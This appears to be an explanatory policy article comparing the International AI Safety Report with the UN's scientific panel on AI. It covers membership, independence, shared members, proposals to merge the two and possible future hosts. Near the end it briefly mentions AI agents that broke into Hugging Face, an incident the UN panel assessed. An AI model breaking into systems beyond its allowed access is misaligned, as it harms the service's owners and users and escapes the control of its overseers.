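| Who chooses the experts | The Chair picks the writers and Senior Advisers; governments and organisations nominate the Expert Advisory Panel | The Secretary-General proposes the members; the General Assembly appoints them |
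| Who settles the text | The Chair, with the writing team | The panel |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Frequency | Two full editions about a year apart, with two Key Updates between them | A report every year, with briefs when needed |
| Main audience | AI summits | Global Dialogue and General Assembly |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN technology office, with staff from two other UN agencies |

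Governments do not approve the text of either assessment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The UN did not adopt the line-by-line approval that makes the climate panel's summaries hard for governments to disown. Governments influence the AI panel by voting on its members.

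The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the stronger claim to represent the world. Every UN member state could vote on its members, whereas the UK's invitations to Bletchley Park largely determined who could nominate advisers for the AI report. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists 40 people, eight of them from African countries. Several of the eight work in Europe or North America, including Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, who is at Princeton. Others work in Africa, including Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria.

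The UN panel is also more open to industry than the International AI Safety Report. Its members include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI. Companies can comment on drafts of the report, but it lists no writer affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Company researchers can tell the panel things that outsiders do not know, but they also help write assessments that may affect their employers.

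The panel's main protection against conflicts of interest is a rule that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create one. The International AI Safety Report has no equivalent published rule and relies on listing affiliations. Members' disclosures are of limited use to readers, however, unless the panel publishes them.

The UN panel answers to the General Assembly, which can question it during its updates and must decide on its membership again when the present terms end in February 2029. Governments that dislike the International AI Safety Report can complain through their nominees or leave, but only the UK decides whether to keep paying for the Secretariat and the writers. The UN arrangement gives more countries a say, but it also exposes the panel to more political pressure when its members seek another term.

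### The people who serve both

Four contributors to the 2026 edition are also members of the UN panel:

- Bengio chaired the edition and co-chairs the panel.
- Teresa Ludermir, of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, was a Senior Adviser.
- Bernhard Schölkopf, who helped to found the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, was also a Senior Adviser.
- Balaraman Ravindran, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, was India's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. His appointment to the UN panel was the subject of UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*.

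A fifth link is administrative. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. He is also the UN's nominee on the list of advisers published by the UK government, so he was able to comment on the International AI Safety Report. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University, a member of the UN panel, helped to write the report's first edition but not the second.

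These people can tell each body what the other is doing, but they are mostly leaders and advisers. None of the 33 people who drafted the 2026 edition under Bengio is on the UN panel. If the series ended, the UN would keep Bengio's experience as Chair but would not automatically gain the specialists who wrote the report's sections or the staff who collected and sorted hundreds of comments.

### The case for two reports

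Pouget and colleagues argued in August 2024 that no single institution could produce the assessment governments need, because the requirements conflict. A report needs the backing of many countries to have political influence, but involving them all slows it down. Broad coverage attracts more governments but can leave a report without a clear purpose. A strict preference for peer-reviewed research protects quality but excludes much of what AI companies know about their newest systems.

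Countries also want different things from an assessment. Many low-income countries, and larger ones such as China and France, may worry at least as much about missing AI's benefits as about its dangers. To them, a report confined to severe risks could seem to reflect other countries' priorities. But if the report widened its scope to suit them, governments such as the UK and the United States might complain that this diluted the material on risk. The United States no longer fits that description, which shows how quickly governments' positions on AI can change.

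The solution Pouget and colleagues proposed, a broad UN assessment alongside a narrower annual report by independent scientists, depended on the UN process being slow and led by governments. Instead, the UN created a panel of scientists and other experts that reports every year and needs no government approval for its findings. It resembles the UN committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists report to the General Assembly without governments approving the text. Pouget and colleagues had considered that committee as a model but thought it would work less well for AI, because radiation science is more stable and less involved in economic and security disputes.

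This weakens part of their case for a separate report. They expected a UN assessment to take several years, but the panel produced one in four months and a brief on a major incident within the same summer and early autumn, so it can evidently work at about the speed of the AI report. The UN has also given up some of the political benefit that was supposed to justify a slower process, because officials who never negotiated the text have less reason to defend it.

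Pouget and colleagues' argument about depth has held up better. They doubted that the UN could match a specialist body on advanced AI, because the UN has to cover many more subjects and lacks a secretariat with the UK institute's technical knowledge. The 2026 edition covered only emerging risks and how to manage them. The UN panel's 40 members have other jobs and cover subjects from agriculture to child safety, so they will struggle to examine those risks in as much detail every year.

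A second report also provides some insurance. Governments would still have one assessment if the UN panel lost funding or members in a political dispute, or if the UK stopped supporting the AI Safety Report. But because the two reports share some leaders, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between entirely separate reports would be.

### The case for merging them

The simplest reason to merge the reports is that the same few people are in demand for both. Bengio, for instance, has had a leading role in each while holding other posts. Reviewers at ministries, companies and charities have to read similar drafts twice. One process with one set of definitions would save time and remove contradictions such as the two meanings of "loss of control".

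Another advantage of a merged assessment is that ministers would at least be arguing about the same text. If two reports differ, a government can cite whichever suits it, and a government that rejects the UN can dismiss the more technical report by associating it with the UN.

The most developed plan for bringing the two together came from the University of Oxford in April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the resolution. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a structure with three levels:

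1. A council of 40 member states would approve the choice of experts and the final annual report.
2. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write that report.
3. Four working groups would supply it with material on capabilities and risks, impacts on society, access to AI, and sustainable development.

The UK AI Security Institute would be vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks, representing the wider network of such institutes. This would keep the two processes aligned and make it easier to integrate the reports "if so desired". The International AI Safety Report could have continued under its own name at first and later become the working group's contribution, supported by the same staff.

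The plan would have given governments more power over the text than they have in either body now. The council could change the experts' wording by a two-thirds majority, or 27 of its 40 states, and any state could add a dissenting footnote. Morse and colleagues preferred this to the climate panel's consensus rule because no one country could block a report. But a two-thirds majority could rewrite a finding it disliked, which might worry scientists at least as much as a veto.

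The General Assembly adopted neither the council nor the fixed working groups. The panel may form working groups as it needs them, so it could still create one on frontier risks and invite the AI report's writers to help. The edition's open licence would already let the panel reuse most of their text. The panel could not easily give the British institute formal authority without other countries asking for the same.

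Pouget and colleagues preferred looser ties. They proposed a written agreement in which the UN would ask for the specialist report each year and explain how it would use it. The two bodies could also send observers to each other's meetings, hold events together and share experts. They warned against closer links because a dispute at the UN could delay the specialist report or create pressure to make its findings match the UN's. They also thought the UN should not rely on the specialist report alone, since countries that had no part in writing it might reject the result.

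The shared members are the only one of these links that clearly exists so far. No written agreement between the two bodies appears to have been published. An outside report can influence the UN without one. Pouget and colleagues gave the example of the Stern Review, which the UN drew on widely. The British government commissioned this economic study of climate change and published it in 2006.

Keeping both reports makes sense for now, provided the AI Safety Report remains the more detailed one and the two agree on terms. Merging them would remove a tested drafting team before the UN has shown it can replace that team. But Pouget and colleagues accepted that if only one process could survive, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. The panel's first year has made that option more plausible than it was in 2024.

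### Who could take over the report

The UK has promised to host the Secretariat only for the time being. Before it made that promise, Pouget and colleagues had compared three candidates for a permanent home:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
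| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The ratings were first impressions, and the one for how well the institutes could withstand disputes now looks too high. It was based on the view that a small group of friendly governments was unlikely to have a serious dispute. Since then the United States, which belonged to the group that planned the network, has refused to endorse the report. China's absence from that group was already a problem, because Chinese companies build some of the leading models.

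The OECD has produced technical reports on a regular schedule for decades, and it wrote the scenarios in the 2026 edition. But its 38 members usually decide by consensus, and China is not a member. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, would avoid some of the rivalry between governments, but it often raises money project by project, which is a poor basis for an annual report.

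The institutes have had the most support in print, though it comes from a fairly small and connected group. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, reported that many researchers wanted the AI report to continue with a focus on advanced AI. Its only citation for this is the paper by Pouget and colleagues. Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who co-wrote that paper, later helped write the 2026 edition. The review also cites Oxford researchers who wanted safety institutes around the world to produce joint reports once or twice a year.

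### Where things stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no known announcement of a third edition, a Chair to lead it, another Key Update or a permanent host for the series. Bengio's last known term as Chair and the contract under which the writers were paid both ended on 31 March.

The series may still continue, since the UK could have extended the arrangements without publicity, as it did when it kept Bengio on after 2025. But by this point in the previous cycle, the writers' contract had been running for months and both Key Updates were out, so there would normally be some public sign by now of an edition due in February 2027.

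The organisers could publish a third edition later, in time for the next AI summit, which is due in Geneva in 2027. They would first need a decision from British ministers or an offer from another host, and then several months to write and review the text.

The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the panel can publish more briefs before then. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, the UN panel published the assessment, although the AI report's team could have responded with a Key Update, the format it had created for sudden developments.
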